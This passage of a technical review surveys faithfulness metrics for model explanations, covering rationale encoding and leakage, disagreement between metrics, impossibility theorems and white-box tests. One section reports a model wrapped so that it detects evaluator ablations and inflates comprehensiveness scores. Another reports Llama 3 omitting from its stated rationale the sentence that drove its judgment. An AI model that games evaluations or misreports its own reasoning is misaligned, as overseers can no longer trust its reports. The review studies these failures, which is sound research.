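Jethani and colleagues address this problem with **EVAL-X**, an evaluator trained independently of the selector's choices. Training masks each feature independently with probability 1/2, so the masking pattern carries no information about the label. Their selection method, **REAL-X**, trains its predictor in the same way, and the selector has to find features that this predictor can use.

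They trained each method on MNIST and measured how accurately its own predictor and EVAL-X identified digits from the selected pixels. BASE-X is a control that resembles REAL-X but trains its selector and predictor jointly.

| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

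L2X's accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X suggests that training the predictor separately accounts for most of the difference. On chest X-rays with two possible labels, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

The table probably overstates how much these methods usually encode. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that kept the fewest pixels while staying within five points of full accuracy. For L2X, that setting kept a single pixel, which can only reach such accuracy through a code. L2X doesn't always rely on meaningless features. People who saw only the ten words it selected from a film review guessed the model's label correctly 84.4% of the time.

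EVAL-X also has trouble with very short rationales. Random masking keeps 392 of the 784 pixels, give or take a few dozen, so the training data almost never includes an image with only a few pixels left. Qin and colleagues similarly argue that random masking trains the evaluator poorly when there are many features.

INVASE's drop in accuracy from 93.1% to 50.3% under EVAL-X may be due more to EVAL-X than to INVASE. Jethani and colleagues observed that INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit. A nearly constant selection can't encode much, so most of the 93.1% should have come from the pixels' values, and an ideal evaluator would have scored close to 93%. REAL-X has an advantage under EVAL-X, because EVAL-X had the same kind of training as REAL-X's predictor.

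Qin and colleagues propose a different check, which uses the original classifier. They first replace the unselected pixels with random values from other images, which makes it harder for a generative network to tell which pixels the selector kept. The network then reconstructs a full image from the selected pixels, and the classifier labels the reconstruction.

### Passing the evaluator without explaining the model

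Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that a rationale can satisfy EVAL-X without using anything about the model except its predicted label. From each film review, they selected the words most typical of that label in the training data, such as words that occur mostly in negative reviews when the model predicted "negative".

| Words selected | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
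|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

The model's accuracy on full reviews was 92.5%. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than 10% as detection, so ten words were enough to avoid it. Someone with access to the evaluator can do this with a single word by testing words until one produces the desired label.

Unlike the corner pixels, these words carry information about the label, since a review containing "awful" is usually negative. But the rationale would be the same for any two models that agreed on the label, even if one relied on the film's title. EVAL-X checks whether the selected values predict the label, which doesn't establish that the explained model used them. Post-hoc accuracy has a related weakness, because a selector with access to the label can pick words that push the model towards it, whether or not those words drove the original prediction.

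### Defining encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a general definition in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. A selection encodes if knowing that the method chose the features $S$ changes the probability of the label, even for someone who already knows their values:

$$p(y \mid x_S = a,\ S\text{ was selected}) \neq p(y \mid x_S = a)$$

They illustrate it with three coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9. If $c$ is 0, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. A selector shows $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0, but never shows $c$ itself. Suppose it shows that $a$ is 1. Given only this value, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, since $a$ affects it only half the time. But the selector shows $a$ only when $c$ is 1, so the true probability is 0.9.

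**STRIPE-X**, the test that Puli and colleagues propose, starts from the EVAL-X score, which here is the average log-probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label. It then subtracts a penalty proportional to how much the act of selection reveals about the label. With a perfect evaluator and the penalty weight of 20 that they use, the scores are as follows (higher is better):

| Features shown | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
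|---|---|---|---|
| The flip that matters, and $c$ | No | **−0.33** | **−0.33** |
| Only the flip that matters | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always $a$ | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X correctly scores the selection that reveals $c$ higher. But if the rationale may contain only one feature, the encoding selector scores higher. EVAL-X provides what Puli and colleagues call *weak detection*, meaning that an encoding explanation never gets the best possible score but can still outscore a non-encoding one. STRIPE-X provides *strong detection*, because a large enough penalty puts every encoding explanation below every non-encoding one. This guarantee assumes accurate probability estimates. With a heavy penalty, an estimation error can also give a non-encoding explanation a bad score.

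Accuracy under EVAL-X would not reveal the problem in this example. The evaluator predicts that the label equals the flip it is given and is right 90% of the time, the same accuracy it would have with all three. Similarly, on one of Jethani and colleagues' synthetic datasets, L2X included the switch for 24% of inputs and REAL-X included it for all of them, but their accuracies under EVAL-X were nearly equal, at 68.4% and 68.6%.

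ROAR, which removes features and retrains the model, doesn't provide even weak detection. Once it removes the flip that matters, the other two flips carry no information about the label, so the encoding selector gets the best possible score. Puli and colleagues prove the same for their version of FRESH, which deletes the selected features instead of masking them.

They also found that REAL-X can encode. They built images from two animal pictures and a coloured patch that determined which picture set the label. When REAL-X could keep only one patch, it always kept the relevant picture and hid the colour, like the selector in the coin example. This is consistent with its perfect record on Jethani and colleagues' synthetic data, where it could keep as many features as it needed. REAL-X appears to encode only when it can't keep both the relevant features and the feature that determines which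 ones are relevant.

A language model's written explanations can have the same gap. In 2024, Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge film reviews and list every word it had relied on. Each review used one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film, and some ended by telling the reader to swap the two. In more than 70% of cases, Llama listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied.

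### Selecting features without leaks

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) sets a stricter standard that rules out two kinds of leakage. **Label leakage** is essentially Puli and colleagues' encoding. **Feature leakage** occurs when a selection reveals the values of features it left out. Suppose the label is the sum of two coin flips, each scored 0 or 1. A selector keeps the first flip if both are 1, the second if exactly one is 1, and neither if both are 0. Anyone who knows this rule can recover both flips, and so the label, although the selector shows only 0.75 flips on average.

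They prove that a selector has no leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the features it selects. To test existing methods, they used a task with ten binary features and computed the best accuracy a leak-free selector could reach at each rationale length. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet (a network for tabular data that selects features as it predicts) all exceeded this limit, which is possible only with leakage.

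Their own method, SUWR, reveals features one step at a time. At each step it either stops or picks the next feature using only the values already revealed, so a hidden feature can't influence the selection. On three synthetic datasets with a switch, SUWR always found the switch. Avoiding leakage didn't reduce accuracy on these tasks. SUWR's predictions on new data had AUCs of 0.810, 0.816 and 0.896, compared with 0.748, 0.774 and 0.842 for REAL-X.

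SUWR must make its first choice before it has seen any values. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that no leak-free method can avoid this when every combination of feature values can occur. A leak-free lender that gave each applicant one reason would have to give everyone the same reason or pick reasons at random, with the same probabilities for every applicant.

Top-k rationales from attribution methods fail this standard too. Suppose the lender names only the factor with the highest Shapley value. If that factor is the inquiries, the applicant must have no delinquency, because a delinquency would have ranked higher. This is feature leakage, but it doesn't make the explanation false. Leakage is a bigger problem when the selector and predictor are trained jointly, because training rewards the selector for encoding information in its choices and the predictor for using it.

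SUWR's guarantee also applies only to predictions by its own predictor, which never receives the hidden features. A lender could train SUWR to imitate the model it used to refuse the applicant, but the rationale would then explain SUWR's prediction rather than the original model's. Oosterhuis and colleagues compare SUWR with other selectors but not with LIME or Shapley values, so their results don't show whether leak-free selection explains an existing model better than attribution does.

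Sufficient input subsets are better evidence for selection when the model is fixed. The search uses no second network that could read a code, and the model's own score must reach the threshold. The method's advantage over attribution methods on short, sufficient rationales therefore doesn't depend on joint training.

Even this safeguard works only if the developer isn't trying to raise the score. Hsia and colleagues wrapped a film-review classifier in a second model that changed the classifier's confidence when it detected that an evaluator had removed part of the text. The average comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, while predictions on full reviews stayed the same.

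A method that does better on sufficiency can also do worse on comprehensiveness. In the loan example, keeping only the sufficient subset lowers the score by 2.5, while keeping only the three factors with the highest Shapley values lowers it by 4. But removing the subset lowers the score by 7, compared with the full 9.5 for removing the three Shapley factors.

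## Why do the metrics disagree?

Researchers who score the same explanations with several faithfulness metrics often get conflicting rankings, on trained networks as well as in the loan example. The metrics might all measure one property noisily, or they might accurately measure different properties. There may also be no attribution that could satisfy all of them at once.

### How much they disagree

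Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested whether metrics rank attribution methods consistently across images in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and explained its predictions for all 10,000 test images with four attribution methods and an edge filter, which ignores the network. They scored the resulting maps with three metrics. Two were versions of AOPC, the average drop in the model's score over a series of pixel removals, with one removing the most relevant pixels first and the other the least relevant. The third was the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the drop in score from replacing that pixel alone.

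They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how much the rankings of the methods differ between images, and $D_e$ is how much they would differ by chance. An alpha of 1 means the ranking is the same on every image, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Researchers often call values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest alpha was 0.48, for AOPC with the most relevant pixels first. This test ranked the edge filter low fairly consistently, and alpha fell to 0.37 without that filter. Alpha for the single-pixel correlation never got above 0.18.

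They also computed the rank correlation between pairs of metrics across the images, separately for each method:

| Metrics compared | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation and AOPC, most relevant first | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Single-pixel correlation and AOPC, least relevant first | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.11 | 0.77 |
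| AOPC, most relevant first, with two different fills | 0.57 | 0.77 |

A low score is good when the least relevant pixels are removed first, so the positive correlations in the third row mean that a map that does well on one test tends to do badly on the other. This is probably because both scores depend heavily on the image. If the network's prediction is fragile, removing pixels in any order lowers its score for the class.

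In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) compared four explanations for a one-line film review. Sufficiency ranked occlusion's explanation first and LIME's last. A metric that counts how many words one must remove to change the predicted label swapped their positions.

To compare the metrics themselves, Chan and colleagues defined **diagnosticity**, the probability that a metric scores a more faithful explanation above a less faithful one. Since nobody knows which explanations are faithful, they paired real explanations with random numbers and assumed that the real one was almost always more faithful. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two models, the language model BERT and a smaller convolutional network (CNN). These are the averages across datasets:

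| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | **76.7%** | **75.5%** | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation as words are added back | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with single-word removals | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

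The last metric did badly mainly because of ties, which don't count as wins for the real explanation. Ties are common because removing one word seldom changes the label. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best, but failed to rank the real explanation higher about a quarter of the time.

A metric's diagnosticity can change from one test to another. Zhao and Aletras later tested normalised versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency on a partly different set of datasets, and both scored below 40%. They also found that diagnosticity varied more between tasks than between attribution methods. Diagnosticity also can't settle the dispute over the film review, where all four explanations came from real methods. Two metrics could each score real explanations above random numbers every time and still rank the real methods in opposite orders.

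In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Barr, Fatsi and colleagues compared three metrics on five tabular datasets. They explained neural networks with three methods, each with four references, ran every combination three times and added random explanations. They conclude that the metrics show "little consensus", but their lists of the top three explanations suggest that one metric, the bottleneck distance, disagrees with the other two. Those two ranked the same three explanations highest, in the same order, on all five datasets. They were PGI, which adds noise to the top-ranked features, and an ablation curve, which tracks the model's performance as features are disturbed in order of importance. Only 4 of the bottleneck distance's 15 top explanations matched theirs.

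The bottleneck distance measures how closely the overall shape of one method's set of explanations resembles the shapes of the other methods' sets, without testing the model. A poor method therefore scores well if most of its competitors are poor in the same way. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that the metric has no built-in notion of faithfulness.

PGI and the ablation curve did differ further down the rankings, and the PGI ranking also changed with the number of features disturbed. On a dataset of spam emails, Barr and colleagues compared versions of Integrated Gradients that differed only in their reference. The version that used examples of the opposite class had the highest PGI when they disturbed up to 11 features. The version that used a sample of the training data was highest from 12 to 41 features, and the version that used the median of each feature was highest beyond that. In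 one setting, random attributions beat the median version.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* compares removal tests with completeness, the requirement that attributions sum to the change in score. It applies Integrated Gradients to a language model's answers to 120 questions. The model sends each token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks, and the choice of experts can change abruptly along the path from the reference to the input. Gradients miss these jumps, so the attributions did not sum to the change in score. On 60 of the questions, the median error was 47% of that change with 200 integration steps and 121% with 50.

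The rankings still beat random orderings for 91% of the explained tokens on deletion and 78% on insertion. Larger completeness errors went with smaller gains over random, but the rank correlation was only −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion, so the errors account for just 5 to 7% of the variation in ranks. Rejecting attributions that failed the completeness check would have discarded many that passed the removal tests.

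### What repeated measurement can fix

Some of this disagreement could be noise. Many metrics fill gaps with random values or test a random sample of feature sets, and explainers such as LIME give different attributions on each run. Noise weakens the correlation between two metrics even if they measure the same thing. A standard formula from test theory describes the effect:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

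$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two metrics, the share of the variation in each metric's scores that would reappear on a second run. Two metrics of the same property with reliabilities of 0.5 would therefore have a correlation of only 0.5. An evaluator can estimate the reliabilities by running each metric twice with different random seeds, then reduce the noise by averaging more runs.

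This can't explain the main reversal that Tomsett and colleagues found. When they filled removed pixels with the average colour, gradient × input ranked highest if the most relevant pixels were removed first and lowest if the least relevant were removed first. AOPC involved no randomness in this setting, so a second run on the same maps would have given identical scores. With 10,000 images, the confidence intervals around the averages were already very narrow, so a larger sample would only make the two conflicting results more certain.

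Tomsett and colleagues trace the reversal to two causes. The first is how the removed pixels are filled in. Replacing all the pixels along an edge with one colour leaves the outline visible, so methods that highlight edges score worse when the most relevant pixels are replaced first. They score better when the least relevant pixels are replaced first, because those pixels lie in large patches of plain colour that contain little information.

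The second cause is a ceiling on the model score. Gradient × input and SHAP give negative values to pixels that supposedly count against the prediction, and the least-relevant-first test removes those pixels first. If the values are right, the score should rise. But the network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so their scores could barely rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, these methods did beat random removal.

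Averaging can show which method does better over a whole dataset, but the low alphas mean that this method may not be the better one for a particular image. This remains a problem for anyone who has to explain a single decision.

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies similar checks and notes that consistency is necessary for a valid metric but doesn't guarantee validity. One of its checks favors metrics for which images that score high with one attribution method score high with all of them. A metric that ignored the explanation and measured only how fragile each prediction was would pass that check perfectly.

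### Metrics that test different claims

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement would remain even if the metrics had no noise. They rebuild eight metrics from three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original input, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Each rebuilt metric ranks explanations exactly as the original metric does.

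| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes from a chosen distribution | The attributions predict the size of each drop |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random feature sets of one size, replaced | Sets with larger attributions cause larger drops |
| Comprehensiveness | The rationale removed | A large drop |
| AOPC | Top-ranked features removed, several set sizes | A large drop |
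| PGI | Noise on the top-ranked features | A large change in either direction |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the rationale removed | A small drop |
| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored, several set sizes | A high score |
| PGU | Noise on the other features | A small change in either direction |

Seven of the metrics average their results, and faithfulness correlation computes a correlation.

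Shanklin and colleagues then consider three possible sources of the disagreement. Researchers could have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as they do with fairness. They could share the idea but test different claims, or test the same claim and differ only in how they estimate it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that these eight metrics test different claims. All eight check a claim against the model's scores, so they share a standard of accuracy. The claims differ because neither a list of features nor a vector of numbers specifies which claim to test.

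The eight metrics share a standard partly because of how they were selected. The framework includes only metrics that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, which excludes ROAR because it retrains the model. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation would reject all eight. Within these limits, better measurement won't make sufficiency and comprehensiveness agree, since a rationale can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary for it.

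Two evaluators can also use the same metric to test different claims. *The Attribution Contract* gives an example from language models, which generate each token from the prompt and their own earlier tokens. When both could receive credit, the model's earlier tokens got 29% of the total attribution and the user's question got 25%. Excluding the earlier tokens changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one. Explaining a token's log-probability instead of its probability changed the ranking even more, with a correlation of 0.47. A deletion test that measures one of these scores therefore doesn't test an explanation of the other.

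### Giving reasons for refusing a loan

The purpose of an explanation may settle some of the choices that faithfulness leaves open. Shanklin and colleagues test this idea on the notices that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse. A procedure from Wells Fargo researchers first groups related features into factors, so that several measures of credit history become one possible reason. It then computes each factor's Shapley value relative to an approved applicant and names the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure ranks possible notices exactly as a variant of faithfulness correlation would, so a lender that uses it implicitly adopts that test of faithfulness.

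They find good support for using a reference near the approval line. A notice has to explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and it should help the applicant see where they fell short. The rule's official guidance also gives an example method that compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

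The guidance supports this choice but doesn't require it. It says lenders may use other methods, and its second example compares the applicant with the average of all applicants.

The choice of reference file can change every reason in the notice. In the loan example, scores above 6 are refused, and the three approved files closest to that line score 5.5. All three include the delinquency and the recent inquiries, so those factors get zero attribution relative to them, and the notice would name the short credit history, the high utilisation or both. Relative to a spotless file, the delinquency and the inquiries have the two largest Shapley values.

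The rules don't settle how to divide an effect that two factors produce together. Splitting it, as Shapley values do, avoids counting the same effect twice. That makes sense if the "principal reasons" are the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the score. But under the guidance, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice doesn't have to report shares.

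Notices are also meant to help applicants correct errors, and splitting credit between factors can make that harder, as it did in the loan example. Crediting each factor with its full individual effect also has problems, so Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. More accurate measurement wouldn't resolve it, because a lender that knew every score its model produces would still have to decide what a "principal reason" is.

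### The best fit depends on the neighbourhood

The choice of claim also favours some explainers over others. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common methods all fit a linear model to the explained model near the input. The methods differ in the inputs they use for the fit and in whether the linear model must match the explained model's scores or its gradients.

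| Method | Inputs used for the fit | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Scores |
| LIME | Random sets removed, with more weight near the original | Scores |
| KernelSHAP | Random sets removed, with Shapley weights | Scores |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Gaussian noise added | Scores |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | Vanishingly small noise added | Gradients |
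| Integrated Gradients | Points on the line from zero to the input | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | Points on that line very close to the input | Gradients |

Their analysis doesn't cover DeepLIFT, Guided Backprop or Grad-CAM, which don't fit the model in this sense.

From this they derive a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of allowed surrogates, such as all linear models, and let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any of them can achieve over all inputs:

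$$d = \min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\,\max_{x}\,\ell\bigl(s(x), g(x)\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, such as the squared error. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error reaches at least $d$. This is because, by definition, every surrogate has an error of at least $d$ on some input, so its error reaches at least $d$ in any neighbourhood that contains that input.

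In the loan example, every linear surrogate is off by at least 1 point on at least one of the 16 possible files, because of the interaction between credit history and utilisation. The surrogate that perfectly fits the applicant's file and its four nearest neighbours is off by 4 points when both of those factors are absent.

The theorem allows the second neighbourhood to be far from the input, so it doesn't prove that two reasonable neighbourhoods will conflict. It also doesn't apply when the explained model is linear, because $d$ is then zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues suggest screening out methods that don't recover a linear model exactly.

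The theorem matters for metrics because, as with infidelity, the evaluator's choice of inputs and loss determines which explainer can score best. A benchmark that removes random sets of features and measures squared error inherently favors KernelSHAP over SmoothGrad. This is legitimate if the metric matches the explanation's intended use, but if the evaluator just used the default settings, the result is weak evidence of which method suits that use.

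### What an attribution can't reveal about nearby inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

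To see the difficulty, suppose a model has one feature, which is 1 at the input and 0 at the reference, and the model scores 5 at the input and 3 at the reference. Any complete method must give the feature an attribution of 2. One model's score might rise steadily from 3 to 5 and keep rising beyond the input. Another's might rise to 6 halfway and be falling when it reaches 5 at the input. The feature gets the same attribution in both models, although increasing it slightly from 1 raises the first model's score and lowers the second's. Conversely, two models that are identical near the input will get different attributions if their scores differ at the reference.

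The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the reference puts some weight outside the region of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any specified way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere, a condition that reasonably large neural networks satisfy.

Now suppose a user has to decide from the attribution which of two behaviours the model shows near the input, such as rising or falling. Let *specificity* be the user's chance of being right when the model shows the first behaviour, and *sensitivity* the chance when it shows the second, each for the least favourable model in the class. Then

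$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss also achieves a total of 1.

This is a worst-case result, and trained models might be easier to explain. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME with small Gaussian noise did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image result is less surprising, because they treated each pixel as a feature and a single pixel rarely matters much.

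The theorem shows that completeness and linearity don't let a user infer how the model behaves near the input. An attribution of 2 still correctly describes the difference from the reference. Some later summaries misstate the theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* says it proves that completeness and linearity can't coexist, and Sarpong and Commey say it shows that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties. However, SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity.

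This also explains how two metrics can conflict when neither is wrong. A completeness check compares the input with the reference, while PGI with small noise tests the model's behaviour close to the input. Under the theorem's assumptions, passing the completeness check implies nothing about the PGI result.

For a linear model, the common methods all identify how the score responds to each feature. For a differentiable model, the gradient correctly describes how the score responds to a small enough change in the input. For larger changes, one can answer a specific question by running the model repeatedly.

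Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries this last option needs to detect whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output can't change faster than its input. For a single feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detection with five random queries and no false alarms. For ten features that may vary together, raising the chance above 90% takes about 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. An applicant who wants to know whether correcting one entry would change the decision therefore doesn't need an attribution, because the lender can correct the entry and run the model again.

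*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by examining how much a user learns about a model from an explanation. Common explanations aren't informative when the user can assume little or nothing about the model beforehand, but they become informative once the user can assume that it is simple or robust. An attribution for a small, smooth credit model may therefore be more informative than one with the same faithfulness score for a large network.

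### Correlated features and retrained models

*The Attribution Impossibility* concerns rankings of features across many trained models. It proves that, when features are correlated, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
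- **Complete:** the ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of attributions that sum to the change in score.

The proof assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce models that rank them in opposite orders. A stable and complete ranking must then be unfaithful to one of those models.

The theorem relies heavily on that assumption, so its relevance depends on how often the assumption holds. The paper argues that it always holds when the features play symmetric roles and training is random, with no built-in preference between them. In a survey of 77 public datasets, retraining the model changed the feature rankings for 68% of them.

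The size of the imbalance between two such features is harder to predict. Boosted trees add one small tree at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. For these models, the paper's simplest formula predicts that at a correlation of 0.9 the favoured feature gets 5.3 times the importance of the other. The measured ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep.

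The conflict doesn't arise if the features are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the training procedure always favours the same feature. Otherwise, one can accept ties by averaging attributions over retrained models. The paper reports that averaging over 25 models reduces the rate of reversals to below 1%.

The theorem doesn't rule out a faithful attribution for one fixed model, so it can't explain why sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree about the same prediction. It does help explain conflicts between removal tests on a fixed model and tests like ROAR, where the retrained model may rely on a duplicate of the removed feature.

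The paper gives lending as an example. If income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, retraining can change which of them a denial notice would cite, which the paper treats as a compliance problem. Averaging over 25 models wouldn't solve it, because the notice has to describe the one model used to refuse the applicant.

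## What do tests with a known right answer show?

Conflicting scores are hard to resolve when nobody knows the correct attribution. Some researchers therefore test explainers on models simple enough that they can read each feature's contribution from the formula and compare it with the explainer's number. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) call this a white-box check in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*

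### Reading contributions off a model

A logistic regression converts a linear model's output into a probability. The probability doesn't split into one part per feature, but the log-odds do:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)} = w_0+\sum_i w_i x_i$$

Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, take $w_i x_i$ as the true contribution of feature $i$.

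They do the same for Gaussian naive Bayes, a classifier that fits a separate normal distribution to each feature in each class. A feature's contribution to the log-odds is the log of the ratio of its two densities:

$$\lambda_i = \log\frac{\mathcal N(x_i\mid\mu_{i,1},\sigma_{i,1}^2)}{\mathcal N(x_i\mid\mu_{i,0},\sigma_{i,0}^2)}$$

Suppose defaulters have used 60% of their available credit on average and other borrowers 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in both groups. This feature then adds $20^2/(2\cdot10^2) = 2$ points towards default for an applicant at 60%, and none for an applicant at 50%.

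Generalised additive models (GAMs) replace the straight line for each feature with a curve, so the score is $\sum_i f_i(x_i)$. The contribution of feature $i$ is the height of its curve at $x_i$.

### Tests on logistic regression and naive Bayes

Rahnama and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier on 20 tabular datasets and explained their log-odds with LIME, KernelSHAP and local permutation importance. The last method replaces a feature with values from other rows and averages the change in the score. For each explained input, they computed the rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions and the sizes of the true contributions. They also repeated the test with three ways of scaling the numerical features. These are the averages over all datasets:

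| Model and scaling | LIME | KernelSHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standardised | 0.50 | 0.40 | **0.55** |
| Logistic regression, min-max | 0.15 | **0.40** | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression, robust | 0.32 | **0.62** | 0.30 |
| Naive Bayes, standardised | 0.55 | 0.40 | **0.63** |
| Naive Bayes, min-max | **0.64** | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Naive Bayes, robust | 0.60 | 0.40 | **0.63** |

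Results also varied widely between datasets. For logistic regression on standardised data, KernelSHAP averaged 0.90 on a banknote dataset and −0.30 on an insurance dataset. When Rahnama and colleagues compared the vectors by Euclidean or cosine similarity instead of by rank, LIME came first for both models on standardised data.

These results are poor for such simple models, partly because of the answer key. The product $w_i x_i$ measures a feature's contribution relative to an input of zero, while a Shapley value usually measures it relative to the average record, which gives $w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$. Suppose a lender's model adds 3 for a delinquency and 2.5 for recent inquiries, and an applicant has both. If half of all applicants have a delinquency and a tenth have recent inquiries, the exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 2.25. The answer key has 3 and 2.5, which reverses the order of the two features,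 so the exact Shapley values would get a rank correlation of −1.

The reference may also explain why scaling matters so much for logistic regression, which Rahnama and colleagues leave as an open question. Standardising a numerical feature sets its average to zero, while min-max scaling sets its minimum to zero. This changes the product $w_i x_i$, even if the model makes the same predictions. For naive Bayes, shifting or stretching a feature leaves the ratio of its densities unchanged, so the reference stays the same, and the scores in the table barely change for two of the three methods.

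Rahnama and colleagues were also surprised that permutation importance beat KernelSHAP. For any additive score, the two methods should give values of the same magnitude if they use the same background records, because permutation importance averages to $\mathbb{E}[f_i]-f_i(x_i)$ and the exact Shapley value is $f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f_i]$. The difference in their performance must therefore come from the background data or the software's estimates.

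The ranking did not hold in a larger test. Using 40 datasets, *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023) found LIME and SHAP more accurate overall than permutation importance. Both methods passed on linear regression but often failed on logistic regression and naive Bayes. The log-odds of a logistic regression are as linear as the output of a linear regression, so the shape of the function can't explain the difference.

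### Models with interactions

Carmichael and Scheirer correct for the reference by adding back the average contributions that SHAP subtracts and converting LIME's coefficients to the features' original scale. They also allow a model to contain joint effects, which creates a new problem because the explainers they test give one number per feature.

They solve this by grouping effects that share a feature and comparing the totals. In the loan example, the short credit history (H) and the high utilisation (U) together contribute 4. The Shapley values for H and U add up to 4, which matches the key, while the one-at-a-time values add up to 8.

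This comparison doesn't test how an explainer divides credit within a group. A vector with 100 for H and −96 for U would also get a perfect score. If a model's interactions link all its features, there is only one group, and the test checks only completeness.

Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 synthetic models and explained them with five methods. Every method's errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP came closest to the true contributions. LIME produced no explanation for a substantial share of the models. Its average error seemed to fall as features were added, because the large models it could still explain were the simpler ones.

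They then trained GAMs and additive neural networks on real data. The table gives the cosine distance from the true contributions, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means no relation. PDP is partial dependence, which averages the model's output with one feature held fixed. MAPLE fits a local linear model with weights from a tree ensemble.

| Data and model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
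| Boston house prices, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | **0.001** |
| Boston house prices, network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | **0.001** |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | **0.000** |
| COMPAS, network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | **0.001** |
| FICO home-equity credit, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | **0.003** |
| FICO home-equity credit, network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | **0.001** |
| MNIST digits, network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | **0.049** |

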